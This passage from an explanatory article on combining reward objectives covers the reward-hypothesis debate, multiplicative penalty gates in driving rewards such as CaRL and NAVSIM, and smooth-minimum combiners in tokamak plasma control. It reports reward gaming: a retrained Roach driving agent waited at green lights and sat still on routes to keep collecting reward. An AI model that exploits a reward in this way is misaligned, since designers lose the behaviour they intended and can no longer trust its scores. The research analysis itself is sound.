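Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. The 0-and-−1 reward can get this ranking badly wrong. A robot that stacks the plates in an unusual order may depart from the ideal policy at twenty harmless steps and score −20, while a robot that follows the ideal policy until it drops the whole stack scores −1. The reward also requires the designer to know the right action in every state, which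 leaves little for the robot to learn.

But their reason supports a weaker requirement than the one they impose. A reward needs to correctly rank the policies that training might plausibly produce, and avoiding large mistakes matters more than avoiding small ones. Under their definition, a reward fails if it misorders even one pair of terrible policies. They leave open how much a designer loses by using the best available approximation, and the loss seems to differ greatly between objectives.

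For LexMax, a large weight on care keeps the loss small. If progress ranges from 0 to 1 with weight 1, and care has weight $W$, the policy with the highest sum falls short of the greatest possible average care by at most $1/W$, because it can gain at most one unit of progress in exchange. Adjusting the weights does not solve the MaxMin example with extremes at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any unequal weights select a policy whose worse component averages 0, when 0.5 is attainable.

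### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

An earlier workshop version of the paper had a blunter title, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. Richard Sutton, a co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the hypothesis that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley wrote on the Alignment Forum that Sutton said, after a 2015 talk on multi-objective learning, that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

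Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In its example, an agent receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company. The paper distinguishes this proposal, which concerns the abilities a reward brings about, from Sutton's hypothesis, which concerns the goals a reward can represent. But it also maintains that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and it treats multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions don't usually generalise.

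In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. A method that handles lists of any length can also handle a single reward, but the reverse isn't true. They add that weighted sums miss some of the best trade-offs, as with the balanced policy above, and that no single number can represent some strict rankings. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all resources to make paperclips.

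Another argument comes from biology. Food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, so their relative value keeps changing. This is evidence against fixed weights but not against a single reward, because a Markov reward can depend on hunger and thirst if they are part of the current state.

Satinder Singh and Doina Precup co-wrote both *Reward is enough* and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which identifies limits to what rewards can express. In the second paper, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through a reward alone. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs. Abel and colleagues found tasks of each kind that no Markov reward expresses.

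One of these is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. Another is to choose a different action in each of two states, when both states offer the same two actions. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states. The two policies that repeat an action are then optimal too, because the reward for an action in one state can't depend on the action chosen in the other.

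Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a task is expressible in a known environment with finitely many states and actions. It represents the task as a set of linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy, and finds such a reward if one exists. They tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible ones fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which kitchen a robot will work in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, even though each possible kitchen has one.

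### When the hypothesis holds

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true. It describes a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does in a run. A Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms.

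Four of the axioms come from classical expected utility theory. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between every pair of gambles, and transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Continuity requires a break-even probability like the one used earlier to compare parking with the risk of a crash. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.

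The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is their own. In terms of the utility $u$ of a history, it requires

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with an extra step $t$ at the start. The extra step may add a fixed reward and may shrink all later differences by a common factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, but it can't change the later part of the run in any other way.

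A household that wants its dishes both put away and unbroken in the same evening satisfies the first four axioms if it values each evening by the lower of two scores, the fraction put away and the care taken, and averages over evenings. It fails the fifth because no single $\gamma(t)$ fits every comparison. Suppose the extra step is an accident that lowers care from 1 to 0.1. Putting away all the dishes instead of half adds 0.5 to the evening's value without the accident but nothing after it, so $\gamma(t)$ would have to be 0. Putting away a twentieth of the dishes instead of none adds 0.05 in both cases, so $\gamma(t)$ would have to be 1.

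Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. The designer can then set the reward at each step to the resulting change in utility. A robot that starts with no progress and puts away half the dishes without damage receives 0.5. If it then breaks enough plates to bring care down to 0.1, it loses 0.4, and the rewards add up to 0.1, the minimum of its progress and care scores for the evening. In general this requires a complete memory of the run, but here two running scores are enough. The two-state task violates the fifth axiom, and later work by Abel and others resolved it the same way, by adding information to the state.

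Memory doesn't help with the four objectives defined on averages, because they violate the classical axioms. Under MaxMin, policies with averages (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie at 0. Mixing each half and half with (1, 0) leaves the first policy's minimum at 0 but raises the second's to 0.5, which violates independence. The same example works for MaxSat with thresholds of 0.5. LexMax violates continuity, because no gain in a lower component justifies even a tiny chance of a loss in the top one.

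Bowling and colleagues point out that constraints on averages can violate both axioms. Suppose the kitchen robot must average at least 0.5 on care and should otherwise maximise progress. A breaks this rule, so B is better. But a coin toss between A and C averages 0.55 on both components, while one between B and C averages 0.3 on progress and 0.75 on care. Both tosses satisfy the rule, so the one that includes A is better because it averages more progress. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) also counts constrained problems among those that no fixed Markov reward can capture.

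Whether this is a defect in the axioms or in the objective depends on what the averages stand for. A company with a yearly limit on emissions across its fleet may reasonably let one clean vehicle offset a dirty one. But keeping a household's plates intact on Tuesday does little to make up for breaking them on Monday. For goals that each run must satisfy, Sutton's hypothesis holds in a weaker form, in which the reward is still a single number but calculating it involves memory. Silver and colleagues allow for this, since in their setup the environment issues the reward and may depend on everything that has happened so far. A weighted sum of current progress and care is much narrower because it leaves out that history.

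Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single number can enforce a threshold on a run's total, but they assume that the agent must then get no reward until the run ends and the total is known. Rewarding the agent for each change in utility as it happens avoids that delay. Their objection about changing preferences is harder to answer. An agent that has learned only the combined return has to learn again when people decide that care matters more, whereas an agent with separate estimates for progress and care can often switch at once. They concede that separate estimates generally take more computation, and the difference grows with the number of objectives.

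## Driving rewards that multiply progress by penalties

Designers can also keep progress from offsetting bad driving by multiplying the reward for progress by penalties instead of adding the two. Each penalty, or gate, is a factor between 0 and 1. A gate of 0.5 halves the rest of the reward, and a gate of 0 cancels it, however much progress the car makes.

### One source of points

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a simulated car on a reward of this kind. At each step $t$ the car receives

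$$r_t=RC_t\,\prod_i p_{i,t}-T.$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car covers during the step, so a full trip is worth 100 points. The factors $p_{i,t}$ are soft penalties that equal 1 while the car follows the rules and fall below 1 when it breaks them.

| What the car does wrong | Factor |
|---|---|
| Drives in an oncoming lane or on the pavement | 0 |
| Drifts from the lane centre | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
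| Exceeds the speed limit | Falls from 1 to 0 over the first 8 km/h |
| Would collide within a second if everyone kept their speed | 0.5 |
| Breaks $n$ of six comfort limits | $1-n/12$ |

The last two penalties apply for 500 steps, or 50 seconds in training. If a car is driving 4 km/h over the speed limit and has just broken three comfort limits, its factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so each metre earns 37.5% of its usual value.

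Serious infractions, such as collisions, leaving the road and running a red light, end the episode, and the car earns no further reward. The terminal penalty $T$ is 1 point for a collision or a red light and 0 for everything else. Swerving into the oncoming lane to avoid a collision is usually worthwhile, because the car gives up only the reward for progress it makes in that lane, rather than the reward for the rest of the trip.

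The multiplication applies only within each time step. The return is still a sum over time, so a minute of speeding doesn't reduce the points the car has already earned.

### Waiting at green lights

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with that of Roach, a driving agent from *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021). Roach's reward adds terms for how close the car is to a desired speed, position and orientation, all set by hand-written rules. It resembles the reward in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019), where the speed term is 1 at the desired speed and falls towards 0 if the car drives slower or faster. The desired speed drops to 0 near a red light, so a car stopped at the light gets the full speed reward.

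When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, it sometimes learned to stay stopped after the light turned green. Lights in the CARLA simulator are often red for a long time and green only briefly. By waiting, the car gave up a few seconds of speed reward and then collected the full amount through the next red phase, with no risk of a collision. In many training runs the car eventually stopped doing this, but it still slowed down when approaching green lights, presumably to catch the next red one. Under the CaRL reward, a stationary car earns nothing, however well it is centred in its lane.

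The summed reward caused a bigger problem when Jaeger and colleagues enlarged the mini-batch, the number of recorded steps used for each policy update. They measured the results with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor below 1 for every infraction.

| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
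| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, Roach got stuck on many routes not driving at all, which still earned good position and orientation rewards. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches reduce the noise in training, making it harder to escape poor solutions like this one. Larger mini-batches are useful because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. With 300 million samples and a mini-batch of 16,384, CaRL scored 64, compared with 31 for the same design trained on 10 million samples. A rule-based planner that received extra information about the test scenarios scored 73.

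These results don't show that multiplying was responsible, because the two rewards differ in other ways too. Roach's reward specifies how the car should drive at each moment, while CaRL's mostly measures progress. CaRL's reward is also capped at 100 points per route, whereas Roach can collect speed rewards for as long as the episode lasts.

A more direct comparison in nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic, favours adding. Jaeger and colleagues trained a version of CaRL that added terms for speed, comfort and time to collision to the progress term, using the same weights as nuPlan's own score. This raised the score from 91.3 to 93.9 when other traffic followed its recorded paths, and from 90.6 to 93.1 when other cars could react. They had also doubled the training data, which may explain part of the gain. In preliminary CARLA experiments, the added terms made driving worse,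 because standing still again earned good speed, comfort and collision rewards. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, so it can't avoid driving and learns to drive well.

### What a crash costs near the destination

Ending the episode after a crash is not a hard constraint, because it only removes the reward the car could still have earned. A crash at 95% of the route reduces the total reward by at most 6 points, 5 from lost progress and 1 from the terminal penalty. The same crash at 10% of the route would reduce it by up to 91 points.

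Suppose a car that has completed 95% of its route can either stop for good or cross a dangerous junction, where it crashes with probability $p$ before making any more progress. Stopping earns nothing more, while crossing earns $5(1-p)-p=5-6p$ on average. Crossing is better whenever $p$ is below 5/6.

The reward also fails Knox and colleagues' first test, which compares a parked car with one that crashes halfway. The parked car scores 0, because the episode ends without a penalty after 90 seconds of standing still. The crashing car scores 50 − 1 = 49.

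These figures don't include discounting, which greatly reduces the loss from a crash early in the route. CaRL's discount factor is 0.99 per step, and its training steps last a tenth of a second, so a point earned a minute later counts for only about 0.002 now. The training routes are about 1 km long. At CaRL's average test speed of 16.4 km/h, the remaining progress is worth at most 4.6 discounted points, even at the start of the route. A crash at that speed therefore loses the car at most about 5.6 points.

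Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ small on purpose, since a beginner that crashes often would otherwise learn to stay parked. Even so, the trained car collided with vehicles at about a seventh of the rate of its predecessor, Roach. A problem did appear in nuPlan, where scenes always last 15 seconds and a car that finishes its route early has no more progress to earn. They found that such agents drove aggressively and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. To fix this, they scaled the original reward down to 40% and added 0.4 points for every step the car survives, so a crash after the end of the route still reduces its total reward.

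### Gates in the NAVSIM score

Researchers also use gates to evaluate driving. *NAVSIM* (2024) is a benchmark that shows a planner a real traffic scene and asks for a path for the next four seconds. It simulates the path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, then computes

$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+5\,EP+2\,C}{12}.$$

- $NC$, for no at-fault collisions, is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
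- $DAC$, drivable-area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- $TTC$, time to collision, is 0 if the car ever comes too close to a collision, assuming it keeps its speed and direction, and 1 otherwise.
- $EP$, ego progress, is the distance covered along the route as a share of what a strong rule-based planner could safely cover.
- $C$, comfort, depends on whether acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within set limits.

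Suppose a plan cuts a corner over the grass but is otherwise perfect. The fraction equals 1, but $DAC$ is 0, so the plan scores 0. An equal-weight average of the five parts would give it 0.8.

The terms inside the fraction can still compensate for one another. A smooth plan that makes half the possible progress scores (5 + 2.5 + 2)/12, or about 0.79. A plan that makes full progress but brakes and accelerates too hard scores higher, at (5 + 5 + 0)/12, or about 0.83. A breach of comfort lowers the score as much as losing 0.4 of the possible progress. Progress can also offset a near miss, since a plan with full progress and a near miss scores 7/12, the same as a plan that stands still safely.

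NAVSIM describes the weights as reasonable and robust. The top three places in the 2024 NAVSIM competition would have been the same with equal weights.

### Multiply first, then average

*ReactDrive* (2026) states that the benchmark computes the score as a product for each scene, then averages over all scenes. The order matters. Suppose one planner causes a collision in the first of two scenes and leaves the road in the second, while another makes both mistakes in the first scene and drives the second perfectly. Both average 0.5 on $NC$ and 0.5 on $DAC$, so multiplying the averages would give each planner 0.25 from the gates. Multiplying within each scene first gives the first planner 0 and the second 0.5, which is the fraction of scenes each drove safely.

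The difference also shows up in published results. TransFuser, a planner that combines camera and laser data, averaged 97.7 on collisions, 92.8 on staying on the road, 92.8 on time to collision, 79.2 on progress and 100 on comfort. Putting these averages into the formula gives 80.1, but TransFuser's actual score was 84.0, presumably because its failures tend to occur in the same scenes, and a scene that already scores 0 can't lose any more.

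Averaging over scenes still lets progress compensate for some collisions. The human drivers in the recordings scored 94.8, with no collisions and 87.5 on progress. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.6 for its best planner, which did slightly worse on collisions but scored 91.6 on progress. A planner that made that much progress in every scene and was otherwise perfect would score 96.5, so it could cause a collision in about one scene in 57 and still match the human drivers' score.

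A gate also makes mistakes in the benchmark more serious, because a single wrong label can reduce a good plan's score to 0. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of NAVSIM that adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights. To avoid unfair zeros, this version ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in the same scene. The driver may have had to enter the opposite lane briefly to pass an obstacle, for example, or the map may be wrong. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this filter could hide important failures, since people don't always drive safely.

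The second version also multiplies scores across two stages of driving. It scores four seconds, then starts the planner from positions near where it ended up and scores four more. Cao and colleagues tested several ways of combining the two stages on 83 planners. Multiplying the scores agreed better with a full interactive simulation than averaging them or using a mixture of both methods. They think this is because most parts of the score are either 0 or 1.

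### How well the score predicts driving

A planner that scores well over four seconds might still drive badly once its mistakes accumulate and other cars react. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short interactive routes in CARLA. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement).

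Among the separate parts, progress predicted the interactive results best, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.71 for staying on the road and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, and these differences were too small to predict much, so the low correlation doesn't show that collisions matter less.

The planner SafeDrive had the best scores for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and came third on NAVSIM. It came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to cautious driving, which leads to penalties for slowness and running out of time on longer routes.

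Their study offers little support for multiplying in particular. Adding the averages for progress and staying on the road also gave a correlation of 0.90. This is not very surprising, because a product of numbers close to 1 behaves much like a sum. If two parts fall short of 1 by small amounts $a$ and $b$, then $(1-a)(1-b)=1-a-b+ab$, and $ab$ is tiny. The combination rule matters most for planners that fail badly on one part, and the sample contained none. The sample was also small, and the planners differed in sensors and training data as well as planning methods.

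### Between a sum and a product

The sum of logarithms mentioned earlier ranks guaranteed outcomes in the same order as the product does, as long as no factor is 0, but the two can lead to different choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one plan always achieves a product of 0.4, while another achieves 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The risky plan has the higher average product, 0.5, but its average logarithm is about −1.20, compared with −0.92 for the safe plan. An agent that learns from the product would therefore choose the risky plan, while one that learns from the sum of logarithms would choose the safe one.

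The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so any chance of a zero makes the average minus infinity. If every way of driving carries some risk of a crash, the best and worst drivers get the same score. Designers can avoid this by replacing 0 with a small number such as 0.01, but then the penalty for a crash is finite again.

The decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described a family of utility functions that includes both sums and products in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. For two components with utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ between 0 and 1, it has the form already seen, a weighted sum plus a term for the combination:

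$$u=k_1u_1+k_2u_2+k\,k_1k_2\,u_1u_2.$$

The constant $k_1$ is the value of an outcome that is perfect on the first component and as bad as possible on the second, and $k_2$ is the reverse. The three coefficients add up to 1, so an outcome that is perfect on both has a utility of 1. If $k=0$, the last term disappears and the utility is a weighted sum. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ shrink towards 0 while $k$ grows, only the last term remains and the utility approaches the product $u_1u_2$. The formula is known as the multiplicative form because, whenever $k$ isn't 0, it is equivalent to

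$$1+ku=(1+k\,k_1u_1)(1+k\,k_2u_2).$$

Preferences have the two-component form if choices between gambles on one component never depend on the level at which the other is fixed. For the kitchen robot, a household would make the same choices between gambles on progress whether care is fixed at 0.3 or 0.9. The household may still value progress more at one level of care than at another, which a sum doesn't allow.

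With $k_1=k_2=0.25$, $k$ is 8 and the coefficient of the last term is 0.5. The balanced outcome B, which scores 0.5 on both progress and care, has a utility of 0.375. Outcomes A and C, which score 1.0 on one component and 0.1 on the other, both get 0.325. This form therefore ranks B first, which no weighted sum can do, but still gives some credit for partial success.

The components are worth more together than separately if $k$ is positive, and can substitute for each other if it is negative. With the constants above, the earlier robot that completes both parts or neither, with equal probability, averages 0.5, while the one that always completes exactly one gets 0.25. If $k_1=k_2=0.8$, then $k$ is negative and the robot that always completes one part does better, with 0.8 against 0.5. These constants would suit someone with two smoke alarms who mainly needs one to work.

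### Where multiplication breaks down

A penalty factor of 0 removes the learning signal along with the reward. A plan that leaves the road by 10 centimetres and one that leaves it by 10 metres both score 0, so the agent can't learn that the first was nearly right. For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues advise keeping the factor for any soft penalty above 0 if an agent can't avoid the penalty early in training. In CaRL, breaking all six comfort limits still leaves a factor of 0.5.

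Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into a related problem in *FlowR2A* with a model that generates driving plans to match a requested score. The model can't learn what went wrong from a score of 0 alone, so they also gave it the separate parts of the score. They found that the highest-scoring plans tend to lie at the edge of what the gates allow, because a safety margin earns no extra credit. Asking for higher scores made the plans worse until they added labels for whether the car was on the road and how close it was to a collision at each moment.

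*DriveWLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) returned to a sum for training. It compared several plans for the same scene, put each part of the NAVSIM score on a common scale, and added the parts with weights. This and a change that reduced updates from scenes where all plans scored alike together raised the final NAVSIM score only from 92.1 to 92.3. Kirby and colleagues' planner predicts each part separately and combines the predictions afterwards, so users can change the balance between caution and speed without retraining it.

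Multiplication also fails when a component is negative. If a car reverses and earns −2 points, a penalty factor of 0.5 improves its reward to −1. Two negative components multiply to a positive reward. NAVSIM avoids this by keeping every component between 0 and 1. CaRL's formula subtracts the terminal penalty after multiplying, because no factor between 0 and 1 could make a crash worse than earning nothing.

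Even with positive numbers, a ranking by product depends on where zero is on each scale. Adding 2 to every progress and care score wouldn't change how a weighted sum ranks A and B. But it changes their products from 0.10 and 0.25 to 6.30 and 6.25, so A now ranks above B. A product makes sense only if 0 on each scale means the outcome is worthless.

Many factors below 1 can also shrink a reward to almost nothing. Ten factors of 0.9 multiply to 0.35. Jaeger and colleagues simulated a planner that handles 84% of dangerous situations correctly on a route with 90 of them. It averaged 14 infractions, and with a typical factor of 0.65 for each, its average driving score was 0.6 out of 100. The first infraction lowers the score by 35 points, but the fifteenth lowers it by less than a tenth of a point, so a planner that has already made many mistakes gains almost nothing by avoiding another.

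CARLA's driving score has this effect because each infraction reduces the score for the whole trip, including progress the car has already made. Suppose a car has completed 90% of its route without an infraction and has an even chance of hitting another vehicle on the last stretch, which would multiply its score by 0.6. If it continues to the end, it averages 80 points, but if it stops, it keeps 90, leaving aside any penalty for stopping. CaRL's reward favours continuing, because the car keeps the points it has earned and gains another 4.5 on average, assuming any collision happens before it makes more progress. Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward so that a perfect trip is best under both measures, but the two can rank imperfect trips differently.

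## Plasma control that rewards the worst-met target

Multiplying reward components still lets a high score on one partly make up for a low score on another. Taking the minimum prevents this, because only the worst score counts. Several teams that train controllers for fusion experiments use a softened minimum because the plasma must meet all of its targets at once, such as having both the right shape and the right position.

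A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber that uses magnetic fields to keep plasma away from its walls. Plasma is a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from their atoms. The Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), at the Swiss university EPFL, has 19 control coils that together must keep the electric current through the plasma at its target value, hold the plasma in position and give its cross-section the right outline. An adjustment that corrects the outline can disturb the position. Some useful shapes are also unstable. For example, a tall, narrow plasma keeps its heat better but is more likely to shoot up or down into the wall.

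Engineers usually build separate controllers for the plasma's current, position and shape, and take care that they don't interfere with one another. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) from DeepMind and EPFL replaced these controllers with one neural network, trained in a simulator. It reads the magnetic sensors and sets the voltages of all 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

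### From errors to one reward

The reward has to turn errors in amperes and centimetres into a single number. Degrave and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Measure the difference between each quantity and its target.
2. If a target has many parts, such as the 32 points that define the outline, merge their errors into one.
3. Convert each error into a quality score between 0 and 1.
4. Merge the scores into one reward, also between 0 and 1, using a non-linear function called a combiner.

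A perfect second of control earns 100 points. If the plasma crosses a limit, such as the maximum current in a coil, the run ends with a large negative reward. This penalty trains the controller to avoid the limits but doesn't guarantee that it will, so Degrave and colleagues advise a separate protection system for any tokamak that can't tolerate a sudden loss of the plasma.

Their combiner was typically a geometric mean or a "smooth max". Both give the largest incentive to improve the worst score, while still encouraging progress on the others. A follow-up by many of the same researchers, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, gives the formula for the second:

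$$\text{SmoothMax}(x,w,\alpha)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,x_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}$$

This is an average in which the weight on each score $x_i$ depends on both the score and a fixed weight $w_i$. With $\alpha=0$ it is an ordinary weighted average. A positive $\alpha$ would put most of the weight on the highest scores, hence the name. The tokamak controllers use a negative $\alpha$, which puts most of the weight on the lowest scores. According to Tracey and colleagues, the reward nearly equals the worst score once $\alpha$ is below about −5.

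Suppose the outline scores 0.9 and the current scores 0.2, with equal fixed weights. The plain average is 0.55 and the geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.2}$, about 0.42. SmoothMax with $\alpha=-5$ weights the lower score 33 times as heavily as the higher one and gives about 0.22. The strict minimum is 0.20.

Under a strict minimum, the reward would stay at 0.20 whatever happened to the outline, so the agent would learn nothing about the outline until the current's score had risen to match the outline's. A smooth minimum gives the agent some signal about every target.

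How closely SmoothMax resembles a minimum depends on $\alpha$ and the number of targets. *Wasserstein Policy Optimization* (2025), which tests a new training algorithm on a TCV task, lists a combiner setting of −0.5 for the standard version of the task and −3 for a more precise version. At −0.5, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.49, not far below their plain average of 0.55, so one target can largely compensate for another. With $\alpha=-5$, a single score of 0.2 alongside ten scores of 0.9 gives 0.36, because the small weights on the ten higher scores add up.

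The combiner works on the scores at each moment, whereas the MaxMin objective discussed earlier compares averages over whole runs. The combined rewards still add up over time, so a good half-second can make up for a bad one.

### Results on the machine

In their basic test, Degrave and colleagues had the controller raise the plasma current, stretch the plasma, move it by 10 cm, change the type of boundary and shut down safely. They considered errors of up to 5 kiloamperes (kA) in the current and 2 cm in the outline reasonable. The controller did better than that in every single-plasma experiment for which they describe the errors:

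| Experiment on TCV | Typical current error | Typical outline error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Tall plasma | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Reversed D-shape ("negative triangularity") | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake" | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

A snowflake has two X-points close together. An X-point is where the magnetic boundary of the plasma crosses itself, and it helps steer escaping particles towards a part of the wall built to take them. The controller reduced the distance between the two X-points from 34 cm to 6.6 cm, but their typical position error was 3.7 cm, far larger than the error in the outline. Rewarding the worst-met target doesn't ensure that all targets are met equally well.

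The 2023 follow-up improved accuracy mainly by changing how errors become scores. Each conversion curve has a "good" error, which scores 1, and a "bad" error, which scores 0.1. For an error $d$ at or above the good value, the score is

$$q(d)=\frac{2}{1+19^{(d-\text{good})/(\text{bad}-\text{good})}}.$$

For a simple task of holding the plasma still, Tracey and colleagues lowered the outline errors defined as good and bad from 0.5 and 5 cm to 0 and 2.5 cm. In simulation, the average outline error fell 65%, from 0.57 to 0.20 cm.

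The same change to the X-point curve failed on the snowflake when they applied it from the start of training. The X-point error rose from 0.67 to 1.20 cm and the outline error from 1.1 to 4.5 cm, although results varied widely between training runs. Training first with the loose curve and then with the tight one reduced the X-point error to 0.29 cm, compared with 0.54 cm for extra training on the loose curve alone.

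Tracey and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the combiner. Early in training, the X-point score is close to 0 and dominates the reward, so improving the outline barely increases the reward, even though a better outline might help the agent discover how to form the X-points. Softening the minimum reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The gains were smaller on the real machine. In the holding task, the outline error fell from 1.21 cm with an older controller to 0.86 cm with the tightened reward, but a controller trained with the new software and the old reward had an error of only 0.70 cm. For the snowflake, the X-point error fell from 3.66 to 1.74 cm, but the plasma began to oscillate vertically, and the controller lost it 0.58 seconds after taking over.

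### When a better score lowers the reward

SmoothMax can lower the reward when a target's score improves, a defect that neither the plain average nor the strict minimum has. With $\alpha=-5$, if the current's score stays at 0.2 while the outline's score rises from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0, the reward falls from 0.221 to 0.214.

This happens because a score loses weight as it rises. The outline contributes a higher number to the average but counts for less, and the second effect can be larger. If $S$ is the reward and $p_i$ is the share of the total weight on score $i$, then

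$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}=p_i\,\bigl[1+\alpha\,(x_i-S)\bigr].$$

For a negative $\alpha$, this is below zero whenever $x_i$ exceeds the reward by more than $1/|\alpha|$. With $\alpha=-5$, improving any score that is more than 0.2 above the current reward lowers the reward. This can't happen at $\alpha=-0.5$, because the gap would have to exceed 2 and the scores lie between 0 and 1, but it can at $\alpha=-3$.

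With the current's score stuck at 0.2, the reward is highest when the outline scores only about 0.46:

| Combiner | Outline 0.46 | Outline 0.9 | Outline 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothMax, $\alpha=-5$ | 0.256 | 0.221 | 0.214 |
| Geometric mean | 0.303 | 0.424 | 0.447 |
| Log-sum-exp softmin, $\beta=5$ | 0.290 | 0.333 | 0.335 |

The last row is another smooth minimum, which takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials:

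$$\text{softmin}(x,\beta)=-\frac1\beta\ln\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\beta x_i}\Bigr)$$

Its derivative with respect to each score is that score's share of the weight, which is always positive, so a better score never lowers the reward. Its values look high for a minimum mainly because of the factor $1/n$. With two scores and $\beta=5$, that factor raises every value by 0.14, which doesn't change how the states rank.

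The defect could affect the controllers that the company Next Step Fusion and its research partners have trained with $\alpha=-5$. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026) describes one for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The researchers trained it using SmoothMax to combine two scores, one for the outline and one for the X-point, so that the agent would not sacrifice one objective for the other. An error of 8 cm scores 0.1 on either target. If something kept the X-point 6 cm from its target, which scores 0.2, the reward would be highest with the outline off by an average of 3.3 cm.

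The agent can usually gain more reward by improving the worse-met target than by making the outline less accurate. At scores of 0.9 and 0.2, raising the lower score by 0.01 adds about 0.011 to the reward, while raising the higher one by 0.01 subtracts only 0.0007. Tracey and colleagues also note that meeting one plasma target tends to help with others, since accurate X-points make an accurate outline easier to achieve.

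The defect therefore matters mainly when the agent can't improve the worst target. This happened in the hardest shape that Sorokin and colleagues tested in simulation, where the power supplies were close to their voltage limit. On average, the X-point was off by 8.2 cm and the outline by 5.2 cm. If the X-point error had stayed the same, improving the outline would have raised the reward only until the outline error fell to about 4.2 cm.

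### Scores on a common scale

Taking the minimum means comparing scores directly, so a score of 0.6 for the current has to be as bad as 0.6 for the outline. A geometric mean is less demanding, because halving every score for one target shrinks all the results by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. Under a minimum, the same change can make a different target the worst one.

The two versions of the TCV task in *Wasserstein Policy Optimization* show how much the reward depends on the conversion curves. Suppose the whole outline is off by 1 cm and the current by 3 kA.

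| Version | Good and bad outline errors | Good and bad current errors | Outline score | Current score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 cm, 5 cm | 0.5 kA, 30 kA | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Precise | 0.1 cm, 1 cm | 0.1 kA, 2 kA | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The plasma is the same in both rows, but the outline is the worse target in the first and the current in the second.

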